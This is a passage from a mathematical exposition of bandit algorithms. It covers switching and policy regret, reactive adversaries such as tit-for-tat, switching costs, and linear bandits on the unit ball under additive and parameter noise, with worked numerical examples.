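Their textbook illustrates this with two arms. Arm 1 gives a reward of 0 in every round of the first half and 1 in every round of the second, and arm 2 does the reverse. Over 10,000 rounds, each arm's rewards total 5,000. Exp3's regret is at most 167, so it earns at least 4,833 on average. A learner who ignores the rewards and picks an arm by fair coin toss in every round averages 5,000. Playing arm 2 in the first half and arm 1 in the second earns 10,000.

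If the best arm changes more often, the guarantee can be even weaker because, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note, the best single arm may then earn very little. Suppose ten arms take turns, each giving a reward of 1 per round for a tenth of the game and 0 otherwise. The best single arm earns 1,000 and Exp3's regret bound is 679, so Exp3 is guaranteed only 321, while picking arms uniformly at random earns 1,000 on average.

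Exp3 can do much better than its guarantee in the two-arm example, but this depends on luck. Suppose that after about 1,000 rounds it plays arm 1 with probability 1/5,000, because arm 1's estimated total loss is about 1,000 higher than arm 2's. If it does not play arm 1 again before the change, arm 2's estimated loss catches up about 1,000 rounds after the change, and Exp3 switches. But it has about a 55% chance of playing arm 1 at least once in the remaining 4,000 rounds of the first half. If it does, importance weighting adds 5,000 to arm 1's estimated loss, and Exp3 almost always plays arm 2 until the end of the game.

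### Competing with a sequence of arms

Tracking regret, also called switching regret, uses a stronger benchmark. It compares the learner with the best sequence of arms j₁, …, j_T that changes arm at most S times:

max over such sequences of Σₜ xₜ(jₜ) − E[ Σₜ xₜ(Aₜ) ].

With S = 0, this is the ordinary expected regret on a fixed table. In the two-arm example with S = 1, the benchmark earns 10,000, so the coin's tracking regret is 5,000.

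One way to keep tracking regret small is to treat every allowed sequence as an adviser and apply exponential weights to the advisers instead of the arms. With N advisers, this gives a bound of √(2TK ln N). Two arms and 10,000 rounds allow 20,000 sequences with at most one change, so the bound is about 629. The bound depends on N only through its logarithm, but the computation soon becomes impractical because allowing up to five changes raises N to about 1.7 × 10¹⁸.

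Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, avoided this problem with Exp3.S, which keeps only one weight per arm. After each update, Exp3.S adds the same small fraction of the total weight to every arm's weight. An arm that has done badly for a long time therefore never falls too far behind to recover. If the learner knows S, the tracking regret is at most

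2√(e − 1) · √( KT·((S + 1)·ln(KT) + e) ),

where e is about 2.718. In the example the bound is about 1,760, so Exp3.S earns at least 8,240.

Lattimore and Szepesvári analyse a similar algorithm that updates its probabilities as Exp3 does but never lets any of them fall below a floor α. Its tracking regret is at most

αT(K − 1) + (S + 1)·ln(1/α)/η + ηTK/2.

The first term is the regret from playing every arm at least a fraction α of the time, and the last comes from noise, as in the proof for Exp3. The middle term replaces Exp3's (ln K)/η, which comes from starting with equal probabilities. Here each phase starts with the probabilities from the end of the previous phase, and the new best arm's probability may be as low as α.

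With the recommended settings for one change, α is 0.01, η is about 0.030, and the bound is about 707. If we ignore noise, the algorithm needs about 150 rounds after the change to make the two arms' probabilities equal.

| Learner | Average reward | Regret against the best single arm | Tracking regret, one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Exp3, guarantee | at least 4,833 | at most 167 | at most 5,167 |
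| Exp3.S, guarantee | at least 8,240 | at most −3,240 | at most 1,760 |
| Exp3 with a floor, guarantee | at least 9,293 | at most −4,293 | at most 707 |
| Arm 2, then arm 1 | 10,000 | −5,000 | 0 |

Preparing for a change weakens the regret guarantee if none occurs. On a table where one arm stays best, the same floor and learning rate guarantee a regret of at most 555, compared with 167 for Exp3.

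No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. An adversary can divide the game into S + 1 equal parts and set a separate hard bandit problem in each. The learner's regret is then at least order √(KT/(S + 1)) in each part and order √((S + 1)KT) in total, even if the learner knows when the changes will happen.

### A benchmark that can change every round

Without the limit S, the learner would be compared with the best arm in every round, and no learner can come close to that benchmark on every table. If a randomly chosen arm gives the only reward of 1 in each round, as in the earlier coin-toss example, the benchmark earns T and any learner earns only T/K on average. So for every learner, some table gives a regret of at least T(1 − 1/K), which is 5,000 for two arms and 10,000 rounds.

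Choosing arms uniformly at random achieves this bound. In every round, the average reward of the K arms is at least 1/K of the largest, so a random choice loses at most 1 − 1/K in expectation. By this standard, no algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee than random choice, even if it uses the rewards it observes.

A useful guarantee therefore has to limit the change in some way. Auer and colleagues let the regret bound grow with the number of changes in the comparison sequence. In the example with two arms and 10,000 rounds, their bound for Exp3.S first exceeds 5,000 at 18 changes, and from that point it is weaker than the guarantee from choosing an arm by coin toss in each round.

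### Means that change or drift

Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that when rewards are random and the means stay constant between changes, no learner can combine UCB's logarithmic regret with quick reactions to change. If a learner's regret is R on a two-armed bandit whose means never change, then for large enough T its regret is at least T/(22R) on some bandit with at most two changes. If R is of order log T, its regret on that second bandit is at least of order T/log T. As in Auer and Chiang's proof, the learner checks the inferior arm too rarely to be sure of noticing when it improves.

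Means can also drift gradually, and then counting changes is not a useful limit. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit the total movement instead. If μₜ(i) is the mean of arm i in round t, they require

Σₜ maxᵢ |μₜ₊₁(i) − μₜ(i)| ≤ V,

where V is called the variation budget. They compare the learner with an oracle that plays the arm with the highest current mean in every round. This benchmark may change arm as often as it likes, because the limit is on the environment.

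Their algorithm, Rexp3, restarts Exp3 every B rounds and forgets everything it has learned. Within one batch of B rounds, Exp3's regret against the best single arm is at most √(2BK ln K). If the means move by a total of v during the batch, some arm stays within 2v of the highest mean throughout. Adding up the batches gives a regret against the oracle of about

(T/B)·√(2BK ln K) + 2BV.

The first term grows with shorter batches because Exp3 restarts more often, and the second grows with longer ones because old observations become misleading. For two arms, 10,000 rounds and V = 1, the best batch length is about 260 rounds, and the bound is about 1,550. In general, the best choice of B gives regret of order (KV ln K)^(1/3)·T^(2/3). An adversarial guarantee is therefore useful for drifting means if the learner applies it to periods short enough for one arm to stay nearly the best.

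The two-arm example also has V = 1, since both means move by 1 at the halfway point, but its tracking bound was only 707. The bound for drift is higher because the same budget also allows many small changes. For example, the means could change about every 464 rounds, with a randomly chosen arm better by about 0.046 after each change. A gap this small is hard to detect in 464 rounds, and what the learner learns about it doesn't help after the next change. Besbes and colleagues use this construction to prove that every algorithm's worst-case regret is at least of order (KV)^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

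In another test, Rexp3 played two arms whose means followed sine waves, in games of up to 40,000 rounds. With V fixed at 3, regret grew roughly like T^0.70, close to the predicted power of 2/3. With V = 3√T, regret grew like T^0.92, faster than the predicted power of about 0.83. If V grows in proportion to T, the worst-case regret does too, and no algorithm can approach the oracle's average reward.

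Stochastic algorithms can also achieve this rate. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that UCB achieves the optimal order if it restarts periodically, uses only a sliding window of recent rewards, or gives older rewards less weight.

### When the amount of change is unknown

The settings above depend on S or V, which are rarely known. Exp3.S still has a guarantee when tuned without S, but the bound then grows in proportion to S + 1 instead of √(S + 1).

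Researchers had largely solved this problem for random rewards by 2019. *A New Algorithm for Non-stationary Contextual Bandits* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm whose regret is on the order of √(KST) or (KV)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), whichever is smaller, and which does not need S or V as inputs. The algorithm occasionally replays its earlier decisions for a while to check whether the rewards have changed.

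In that result, S counts every change in the reward distributions, including those of arms that are never the best. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) counts only changes in which arm is best. With S defined this way, its algorithm has regret of order √(KT(S + 1)), up to logarithmic factors, again without knowing S.

Progress was slower for adversarial rewards. *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (2021) reports that the best guarantee known at the time for an unknown S was of order √(ST) + T^(3/4). For 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000, while √T is 100. Marinov and Zimmert proved in 2021 that no algorithm can achieve the optimal rate for every S at once if the adversary can react to the learner's choices. Their proof does not cover an oblivious adversary.

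Deciding how much to explore is difficult. To detect changes quickly, a learner has to keep trying arms that look inferior, which adds too much regret if nothing changes. Qian and Wei (2026), in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, point out that if an arm does improve, the benefit of finding it can offset the regret from exploring.

In a version of their example with 10,000 rounds, arm 1 always has a loss of 1/2. Arm 2 has a loss of 1, except that in each block of 100 rounds it may drop to 0 for up to 50 rounds. If there is no drop, a learner who tries arm 2 in one round out of ten has about 5 more loss per block than one who always plays arm 1. If the drop lasts 50 rounds, the exploring learner notices it after about 10 and ends the block with at least 15 less loss.

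The best policy in each block depends on whether a drop is coming, which the learner does not know. Qian and Wei's algorithm adjusts how often it explores from block to block, which keeps its regret at the optimal order, up to logarithmic factors, against both the best single arm and the best arm in every round. However, it must be given the number of changes, and the losses must stay constant between changes.

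*Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary* (Zhang, 2026) removes both restrictions. Its algorithm has tracking regret of order √((S + 1)KT)·(log T)⁴ on every fixed table, for every S at once. The algorithm starts with a version of Exp3.S that has a low learning rate. In about half the rounds, chosen at random, it shifts a little probability towards individual arms to test whether any of them does better than the current strategy over some interval. The intervals have lengths 1, 2, 4 and so on, so that a few of them can cover any period in which the comparison sequence stays with one arm. When the estimated gains from these tests are large enough to offset the added regret from faster learning, the algorithm doubles the learning rate and restarts. It never has to estimate the number or timing of the changes.

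This settles how tracking regret grows with S, K and T against an oblivious adversary, up to logarithmic factors, but those factors are large. For 10,000 rounds, (log T)⁴ is about 7,200. Even if the unstated constant were 1, the bound for two arms and one change would fall below T only when T exceeds a trillion.

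## Rewards that react to earlier choices

The rewards in the last section changed over time, but not in response to the learner. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) gives the example of an investor who holds one stock at a time. Small trades have no measurable effect on the market, so an oblivious adversary is a fair model. A large fund moves prices when it buys, so its past choices affect its later rewards. A reactive adversary can represent this, and Exp3 keeps its regret bound, but the bound no longer limits how much more the learner could have earned by always playing another arm.

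### Why Exp3 keeps its bound

The proof for Exp3 requires each estimated loss to be right on average when the learner draws its arm. A reactive adversary must still finish each row of the table before that draw, so importance weighting still gives the right average. The remaining steps are algebra that works for any numbers between 0 and 1. Lattimore and Szepesvári note that the result extends to reactive adversaries "without changing the analysis", but they leave open whether the regret still makes sense against such adversaries.

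To see the difficulty, let xₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the reward in round t when the learner's choices so far are a₁, …, aₜ. The ordinary regret against arm i is then

E[ Σₜ xₜ(A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, i) − Σₜ xₜ(A₁, …, Aₜ) ].

The first sum adds up arm i's reward in each round, given the history that the learner's own choices produced. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, compare this to a player who "somehow manages to secretly play" one sequence of actions while the adversary responds to another.

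### The prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose a learner plays 1,000 rounds against a tit-for-tat opponent, who cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous choice.

A learner who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 999, a total of 1,004. Always cooperating would have earned 3,000, or 1,996 more. Yet always defecting has zero ordinary regret, because the opponent cooperated once and then defected 999 times, and cooperating against those same moves would have earned only 3.

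| Strategy | Total reward | Total of the other choice against the same moves | Ordinary regret | Shortfall from the best constant choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1,004 | 3 | 0 | 1,996 |
| Always cooperate | 3,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

Exp3's guarantee prevents it from doing well here. Against any move, defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating, so every round of cooperation adds at least 1 to the ordinary regret. For rewards between 0 and 5, Exp3's bound over 1,000 rounds is about 263, so it cooperates at most about 263 times on average. Each round of cooperation lowers its current reward by at least 1 and raises its next reward by at most 4. Its average total is therefore at most about 1,004 + 3 × 263, which is less than 1,800.

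The result is no better if both players learn. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use a version of the prisoner's dilemma that rewards each player 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection. Two players who keep their ordinary regret low end up with 0.2 each per round, while two tit-for-tat players get 0.6 each.

An algorithm can even reduce its ordinary regret by making the benchmark worse. Arora and colleagues remark that such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". For example, if the adversary responds to some arm by setting every arm's reward to zero in the next round, an algorithm that plays that arm repeatedly receives almost no reward and has almost no regret.

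### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues propose a benchmark that includes the adversary's reaction. Policy regret is

maxᵢ Σₜ xₜ(i, …, i) − E[ Σₜ xₜ(A₁, …, Aₜ) ].

The first sum is what the learner would have earned by playing arm i from the start, with the adversary responding to those plays. Against an oblivious adversary, policy regret and ordinary regret are the same. The last column of the table shows policy regret in the prisoner's dilemma.

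No learner can keep policy regret small against every reactive adversary. Suppose there are two arms, T rounds, and no reward in the first round. In one environment, both arms give a reward of 1 in every later round if the learner's first choice was arm 1, and 0 otherwise. A second environment is the same, except that the first choice must be arm 2. The learner has no feedback before its first choice, so it picks arm 1 with the same probability p in both environments. Its expected total reward is p(T − 1) in the first and (1 − p)(T − 1) in the second, while always playing the right arm gives T − 1. The larger of the two policy regrets is therefore at least (T − 1)/2, or about 5,000 for 10,000 rounds. The ordinary regret is zero in both environments, because the two arms always give the same reward.

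Arora and colleagues also describe an adversary that repeats Exp3's calculations and sets each arm's loss equal to the probability with which Exp3 is about to play it. With two arms, Exp3's expected loss in a round is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is at least 1/2, so its expected loss over 10,000 rounds is at least 5,000. With the recommended learning rate, a player who chose arm 1 in every round would lose only about 84. The adversary would estimate arm 1's loss by dividing the observed loss by the arm's probability, which gives exactly 1 each round. Arm 1's estimated total would therefore rise steadily, and its probability, and so its loss, would fall towards zero.

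### Opponents with a short memory

Both of these adversaries remember the whole game. Policy regret becomes manageable if the rewards in each round depend only on the current choice and the previous m choices. An oblivious adversary has m = 0, and a tit-for-tat opponent has m = 1.

Under this assumption, Arora and colleagues can convert any bandit algorithm whose ordinary regret is small against reactive adversaries. They divide the game into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. At the start of each block, the algorithm draws an arm, and the learner plays it for the whole block. The algorithm then receives the block's average reward as if it came from a single round. If R(J) is the algorithm's regret bound for J rounds, the policy regret is at most

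τ·R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

After the first m rounds of a block, the adversary remembers only the current arm, so the rewards are the same as if the learner had played that arm from the start. In each of the first m rounds, the reward can differ from this by at most 1, which gives the second term. The first term is the algorithm's regret over T/τ blocks, each τ rounds long, and the last term covers any leftover rounds.

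With Exp3, the first term is √(2τTK ln K), which grows with the block length τ, while the second term shrinks. Blocks of order T^(1/3) give a policy regret of order T^(2/3). For two arms, 10,000 rounds and m = 1, blocks of 25 rounds divide the rounds evenly, and the bound on policy regret is about 833 + 400 = 1,233. The bound on ordinary regret is about 167.

Exp3 learns to cooperate with tit-for-tat if it keeps each choice for a block of rounds. In blocks of ten rounds, cooperation averages 3 per round after a block of cooperation and 2.7 after a block of defection. Defection averages 1.4 and 1, respectively, so cooperation earns at least 1.6 more per round in either case. Over 100,000 rounds, Exp3's guarantee then limits defection to about 5% of the blocks on average. Without blocks, the same guarantee limits cooperation to less than 3% of the rounds.

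The learner doesn't need to know m, as long as its blocks are longer than m rounds. If it knows m, it can leave the first m rounds of each block out of the average. The algorithm that receives these averages then faces an oblivious adversary, so it needs only a weaker guarantee. Researchers still assume limited memory. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), for example, assumes that the opponent's response settles once the learner has kept the same policy for m episodes.

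### Paying for every switch

Switching costs are a simple case of m = 1. The learner loses 1 each time it changes arm, as an investor pays commission on each trade, and the adversary is otherwise oblivious. Playing the same arm throughout avoids this loss, so the policy regret is the ordinary regret on the reward table plus the expected number of switches.

If rewards come from fixed distributions, the switching cost makes little difference, because the learner can sample each arm in long runs. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues divide the game into stages of T^(1/2), T^(3/4), T^(7/8) rounds and so on. In each stage the learner plays each remaining arm in a single run, then drops those that look clearly worse. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, the first four stages last 100, 1,000, 3,162 and 5,623 rounds, and a fifth covers the rest, so the learner makes at most ten switches. An arm that survives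 a stage of length L probably has a gap of order 1/√L or less. The next stage lasts √T × √L rounds, so it adds regret of order √T. The total is close to √T, apart from factors that grow extremely slowly.

Rouyer, Seldin and Cesa-Bianchi report in *An Algorithm for Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits with Switching Costs* (2021) that when the gaps Δᵢ are fixed, about log T switches are enough for the optimal regret of order Σ(ln T)/Δᵢ.

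*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proves that, with switching costs, the minimax regret against an adversary is of order K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The stochastic and adversarial minimax rates are the same in the basic problem, but switching costs make them differ by a factor of about T^(1/6), which is 10 for a million rounds.

Dekel and colleagues also show that an algorithm with ordinary regret of order T^α must make about T^(2(1−α)) switches on some table. For Exp3, α is 1/2, so an adversary can make it switch in a constant fraction of the rounds, again up to logarithmic factors. Exp3 therefore needs blocks or some other limit on switching when switches are heavily penalized.

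### A random walk that hides the better arm

The lower bound relies on rewards that depend on one another across rounds. In the simplest version, from Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, the loss of arm 1 follows a random walk whose steps are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The loss of arm 2 always differs from that of arm 1 by a small gap ε, and a coin toss before the game decides whether it is higher or lower. A learner who stays on one arm sees only the steps of the walk, which look the same whichever arm is better. When the learner switches, the loss changes by a step plus or minus ε, so only switches give information about which arm is better.

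The learner needs about 1/ε² switches to detect a gap of ε hidden by steps of size 1, and it loses 1 per switch. If it switches far less often, it can only guess which arm is better and loses about εT/2. With ε = T^(−1/3), both losses are of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, the gap is 0.01, and the learner must either switch about 10,000 times or lose about 5,000 by guessing.

This walk doesn't stay between 0 and 1. After a million rounds it is typically about 1,000 away from its starting point, and steps small enough to keep it in range would be too small to hide a gap of 0.01. Dekel and colleagues solve the problem with a multi-scale random walk, in which each round's value is a random step away from the value in an earlier round, called its parent. To find a round's parent, they write the round's number in binary and change the last 1 to 0. Round 180 is 10110100 in binary, so its parent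 is 10110000, or round 176.

Over a million rounds, each value is then the sum of at most 20 steps, so the losses stay in range with high probability even if the steps are large enough to hide the gap. Each switch also separates at most 20 rounds from their parents, which limits the number of useful comparisons the learner gets. With independent losses, a learner could instead compare the averages of two long runs after a single switch.

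The explicit lower bound, K^(1/3)·T^(2/3)/(100 log₂ T), is very small in practice. For two arms and a million rounds it is about 6, and it overtakes the earlier bound of √(KT)/20 only after hundreds of trillions of rounds. Its importance lies in the growth rate, which Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, has since determined up to a constant factor. The minimax regret is of order

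K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) / (log(2 + T/K))^(2/3),

or T if that is smaller. Playing a single arm throughout each block is therefore slightly wasteful. Gan's algorithm switches at random times within a block and gives more weight to the losses just before and after a switch. Movements that affect both arms have had little time to build up between those rounds, so the comparison is more precise.

The table shows how the minimax regret grows with T for a fixed number of arms, ignoring logarithmic factors.

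| Environment | Learner sees one reward | Learner sees all rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rewards, switching costs | √T | √T |
| Oblivious adversary | √T | √T |
| Oblivious adversary, switching costs | T^(2/3) | √T |
| Adversary that remembers two or more earlier choices | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Adversary with unlimited memory | T | T |

Seeing every reward helps with switching costs, because the learner can compare the arms without switching, but it does not help against a more general adversary with a memory of two. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove this by giving both arms the same loss in each round, equal to the loss, including any switching cost, that the learner would have incurred one round earlier in the game with switching costs. The learner therefore sees both losses but learns nothing about the arm it did not play.

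With switching costs, a single algorithm can still adapt to easier rewards, but its regret then depends on 1/Δ² instead of the usual 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the arms' means. *Better Best of Both Worlds Bounds for Bandits with Switching Costs* (Amir, Azov and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm whose regret against an adversary is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. If the means can move together but the gap stays constant, its regret is of order (log T)/Δ² or T^(2/3), whichever is smaller. The paper also proves that any algorithm with the adversarial guarantee must have regret of about 1/Δ² in some of these environments, as long as this is below T^(2/3). For a gap of 0.05, 1/Δ² is 400, while 1/Δ is 20.

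All these results assume that the adversary fixes the table in advance. *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (2018) points out that a reactive adversary can force linear regret on any algorithm once switching has a cost. With two arms and a switching cost of 1, for example, it can give reward 0 to the arm the learner has just played and 1 to the other. The learner then earns 0 by staying and a net 0 by switching. One of the arms has reward 1 in at least about half the rounds, so the ordinary regret over 10,000 rounds is at least about 5,000. But the adversary would also have given nothing to a learner who always played that arm, so always playing one arm has no policy regret.

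### When both kinds of regret can be low

A learner facing tit-for-tat cannot keep both ordinary regret and policy regret low in a long game, because low ordinary regret requires it to defect almost always. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that the two goals can conflict in this way even when the adversary's memory is short. In a version of the paper's example, both arms give a reward of 0 unless the learner's last two choices were both arm 1, in which case arm 1 gives 1/2 and arm 2 gives 1.

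Always playing arm 1 earns about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, the most any strategy can earn. Its ordinary regret is also about 5,000, because arm 2 would have paid twice as much in almost every round. A learner that repeats the sequence 1, 1, 2 has no ordinary regret but earns only about 3,333. No learner with low ordinary regret can do much better, because it must usually choose arm 2 when that arm pays 1, and then neither arm pays again until it has played arm 1 for two more rounds.

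Arora and colleagues argue that such adversaries are unlikely in practice, since a self-interested opponent tries to increase its own reward rather than the learner's regret. They prove that two players in a repeated game both have low policy regret if both use stable algorithms with low ordinary regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's last m moves would barely change its probabilities of choosing each action. For Exp3, these changes add up to order m√T over a game of T rounds. The result uses a version of policy regret that replaces only the learner's last m choices before each round. A stable opponent would have responded to the replaced choices in almost the same way, so policy regret is nearly equal to ordinary regret.

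Players can have low policy regret without cooperating. Two Exp3 players in the prisoner's dilemma both learn to defect and earn about 1 per round. Neither would gain by always cooperating, because an Exp3 opponent would still learn to defect. Tit-for-tat does not satisfy the theorem's conditions because changing a single move completely changes its response.

Policy regret also allows outcomes that ordinary regret rules out. When all players have low ordinary regret, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action if the others carried on as before. Arora and colleagues define a policy equilibrium, which takes the others' reactions into account, and prove that every coarse correlated equilibrium is a policy equilibrium, but not the reverse. In one of their games, the second player gets the same reward whatever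 happens and punishes the first player for choosing action b. Always choosing action a earns the first player 3/4 per round. Action b would earn 1 against the same moves by the second player, but always choosing b would earn almost nothing once the punishment began. Always choosing a is therefore part of a policy equilibrium but not of a coarse correlated one.

Liu and colleagues object that the 2018 analysis requires opponents who hardly respond to recent moves, and that it compares the learner only with constant actions. Their measure, repeated policy regret, also compares the learner with strategies that respond to the opponent and change over time. Two players who use tit-for-tat have low regret by this measure, although their ordinary regret grows linearly. But repeated policy regret can itself grow linearly in the worst case, so Liu and colleagues have to limit how much the comparison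 strategy changes and how far back it and the opponents can remember.

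## Linear rewards on a ball: random noise can be harder than an adversary

With a fixed set of arms and rewards between 0 and 1, the adversarial problem is always at least as hard as the stochastic one. In linear bandits this order can reverse. Each arm of a linear bandit, usually called an action, is a vector a = (a₁, …, a_d) that the learner knows, such as a list of an advertisement's features. Its expected reward is the inner product

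⟨a, θ⟩ = a₁θ₁ + … + a_dθ_d,

where each entry of the unknown vector θ is the value of one feature. A reward from one action therefore gives information about others, and a learner can cope with infinitely many actions.

In the usual stochastic model, the reward in round t is ⟨a, θ⟩ + ηₜ, where ηₜ is random noise with mean zero. In the adversarial model, the reward is ⟨a, θₜ⟩, and an adversary chooses a new vector θₜ for every round. Both models compare the learner with the best single action.

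### Two rates for the same ball

Suppose the learner may choose any vector in the d-dimensional unit ball, meaning any vector of length at most 1. For normal noise with variance 1, Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that every learner has regret of at least d√T/(16√3) for some θ. Yet Sébastien Bubeck, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Sham Kakade published an algorithm in 2012 whose regret is of order √(dT log T) against every sequence of vectors θₜ of length at most 1. For d = 100 and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the stochastic regret is 100,000 and the adversarial regret is 10,000.

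The reversal concerns how regret grows with the dimension. With the textbook's constants and logarithms, the stochastic lower bound in this example is about 3,600 and the adversarial upper bound, 2√(3dT ln T), is about 129,000, so we cannot tell from these bounds which problem is harder at this size. The lower bound exceeds the upper bound only when d is greater than 9,216·ln T, which is more than 180,000 dimensions in any game long enough for both bounds to apply.

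The stochastic rate follows from how little the learner can find out about each coordinate of θ. The squares of an action's coordinates add up to at most 1, so over T rounds they add up to at most T, an average of at most T/d for each of the d coordinates. With noise of variance 1, the learner can then tell the sign of a coordinate of θ only if its size is at least of order √(d/T). If all d coordinates are about that size, the length of θ is of order d/√T, and the best action earns about d√T in total. A learner who gets many of the signs wrong loses a constant fraction of this. In the textbook's construction for the example, every coordinate of θ is 0.0014 or −0.0014, the best action earns about 14,400 over the million rounds, and the learner loses at least a quarter of that.

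With K separate arms, the smallest detectable gap is also of order √(K/T). The best arm benefits from only one such gap, so the regret is √(KT), whereas the best action on the ball benefits from all d coordinates.

### Noise that no vector can produce

The vector θ in this construction has length 0.014, well within the adversary's limit, but the noise puts the construction outside the adversarial guarantee. For a fixed set of arms, the guarantee carries over because an adversary could have chosen any table of random rewards. On the ball, the adversary can choose only linear rewards. If action a earns 0.2, then −a must earn −0.2, and the zero vector must earn 0. Additive noise breaks this rule. With ηₜ = 0.3, the same two actions earn 0.5 and 0.1 and the zero vector earns 0.3, and no vector θₜ gives these rewards.

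Ezer, Peled-Cohen and Mansour (2026), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits with Parameter Noise*, describe the noisy reward as a misspecified linear function because its expectation is linear in the action but its realised value is not. The adversarial model therefore doesn't contain the usual stochastic one. Separate arms avoid this problem because they correspond to the d basis vectors, which have a 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere, so any row of rewards is a valid θₜ.

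The adversarial algorithm for the ball depends on exact linearity. It keeps an average action Ā inside the ball, and usually plays the vector of length 1 in the same direction. With probability 1 − ‖Ā‖, where ‖Ā‖ is the length of Ā, it explores instead, by playing a randomly chosen basis vector or its negative. If it explores with U and observes the loss y, its estimate of the whole loss vector is

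d · y · U / (1 − ‖Ā‖).

As in the proof for Exp3, the regret depends on the average square of the estimates. Without noise, the loss is, up to sign, one coordinate of a vector of length at most 1, so its square averages at most 1/d. Additive noise of variance 1 raises that average to about 1. This makes the squared estimates about d times as large, and the regret grows by a factor of √d. Lattimore and Szepesvári note that the same algorithm, with a different learning rate, has regret of order d√(T log T) under additive noise if the rewards stay between −1 and 1.

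### When the vector itself is random

There is a stochastic model that the adversarial one does contain. Suppose the environment draws θₜ afresh in every round from a fixed distribution with mean θ and covariance matrix Σ. Lattimore and Szepesvári call this parameter noise. Ezer and colleagues suggest online advertising as an example, with θₜ describing the tastes of a randomly chosen visitor. The reward is

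⟨a, θₜ⟩ = ⟨a, θ⟩ + ⟨a, θₜ − θ⟩.

The second term is mean-zero noise with variance aᵀΣa, which depends on the action. If the learner halves the length of an action, the expected reward and the standard deviation of the noise both halve, so the shorter action is just as informative. With additive noise, only the expected reward halves, so the learner needs four times as many plays to learn the same amount.

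On the ball, parameter noise is also much smaller. If an action is drawn uniformly at random from the unit sphere, the squares of its coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d, and the product of two different coordinates averages zero. The average variance of the noise is therefore tr(Σ)/d, where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of the d coordinates of θₜ. If θₜ always has length 1, then tr(Σ) = 1 − ‖θ‖², so the average variance is 1/d when the mean vector θ is zero and less otherwise.

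For d = 100, the noise has a variance of about 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 1 in the additive model. This smaller noise accounts for the whole difference between the two rates. *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* (Zhang, Hadiji and Combes, 2025) proves a lower bound for additive noise with standard deviation σ. On the unit ball, the bound is of order dσ√T + d‖θ‖, or ‖θ‖T if that is smaller. With σ = 0.1, the main term is 100 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10,000, the same as the adversarial figure.

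The limit on the length of θₜ is essential here. Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that if the adversary could choose vectors of length √d, the average variance would be 1 and the regret would again grow in proportion to d.

### A coordinate that absorbs the noise

We can make additive noise fit the adversarial model by adding one coordinate to every action. The learner treats each action a as (a, 1), and the adversary's vector becomes (θ, ηₜ). Their inner product is

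⟨a, θ⟩ + 1·ηₜ,

which is exactly the noisy reward. The last term is the same for every action, so it cancels when we compare the learner with the best action. An adversarial algorithm that has a regret bound for the extended actions therefore has the same bound for the stochastic problem, provided the noisy rewards stay within the range it allows.

But the extended actions form a flat copy of the ball at height 1 rather than a ball around the origin, so they include neither the zero vector nor any pair of opposite actions. On the original ball, an adversary limited to vectors of length 1 has to spread its variance over d directions to make all of them noisy. On the extended set, it can put all the variance into the last coordinate, which adds the full variance to every action's reward.

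No algorithm can achieve regret of order √(dT) on the extended set, because the reduction would then give the same regret for additive noise on the ball, contradicting the stochastic lower bound. Lattimore and Szepesvári derive the same conclusion for a unit ball moved two units away from the origin. Ohad Shamir had already shown that cutting a cap off the ball raises the achievable regret from about √(dT) to about d√T.

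Separate arms need no extra coordinate because the entries of a basis vector add up to 1, so adding ηₜ to every coordinate of θ adds ηₜ to every reward. The same trick works for any action set on a hyperplane that does not pass through the origin.

If the learner knows that the noise is additive, Lattimore and Szepesvári advise, "strangely enough", running an adversarial algorithm on the extended actions. If the learner doesn't know which model applies, running the algorithm on the original actions usually works too, but it may need different tuning.

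### How low regret can go with a random vector

Since parameter noise is a special case of the adversarial model, every adversarial upper bound applies to it. Ezer and colleagues show that a learner can do better when θₜ varies little. On the unit ball, if the learner knows the covariance matrix, their algorithm has regret of order

d + √(dT·tr(Σ)),

up to logarithmic factors, with high probability. They also prove a lower bound of order √(dT·tr(Σ)) for games of at least d rounds. In the example, with tr(Σ) = 1, this is 10,000, but with tr(Σ) = 0.01 it is only 1,000.

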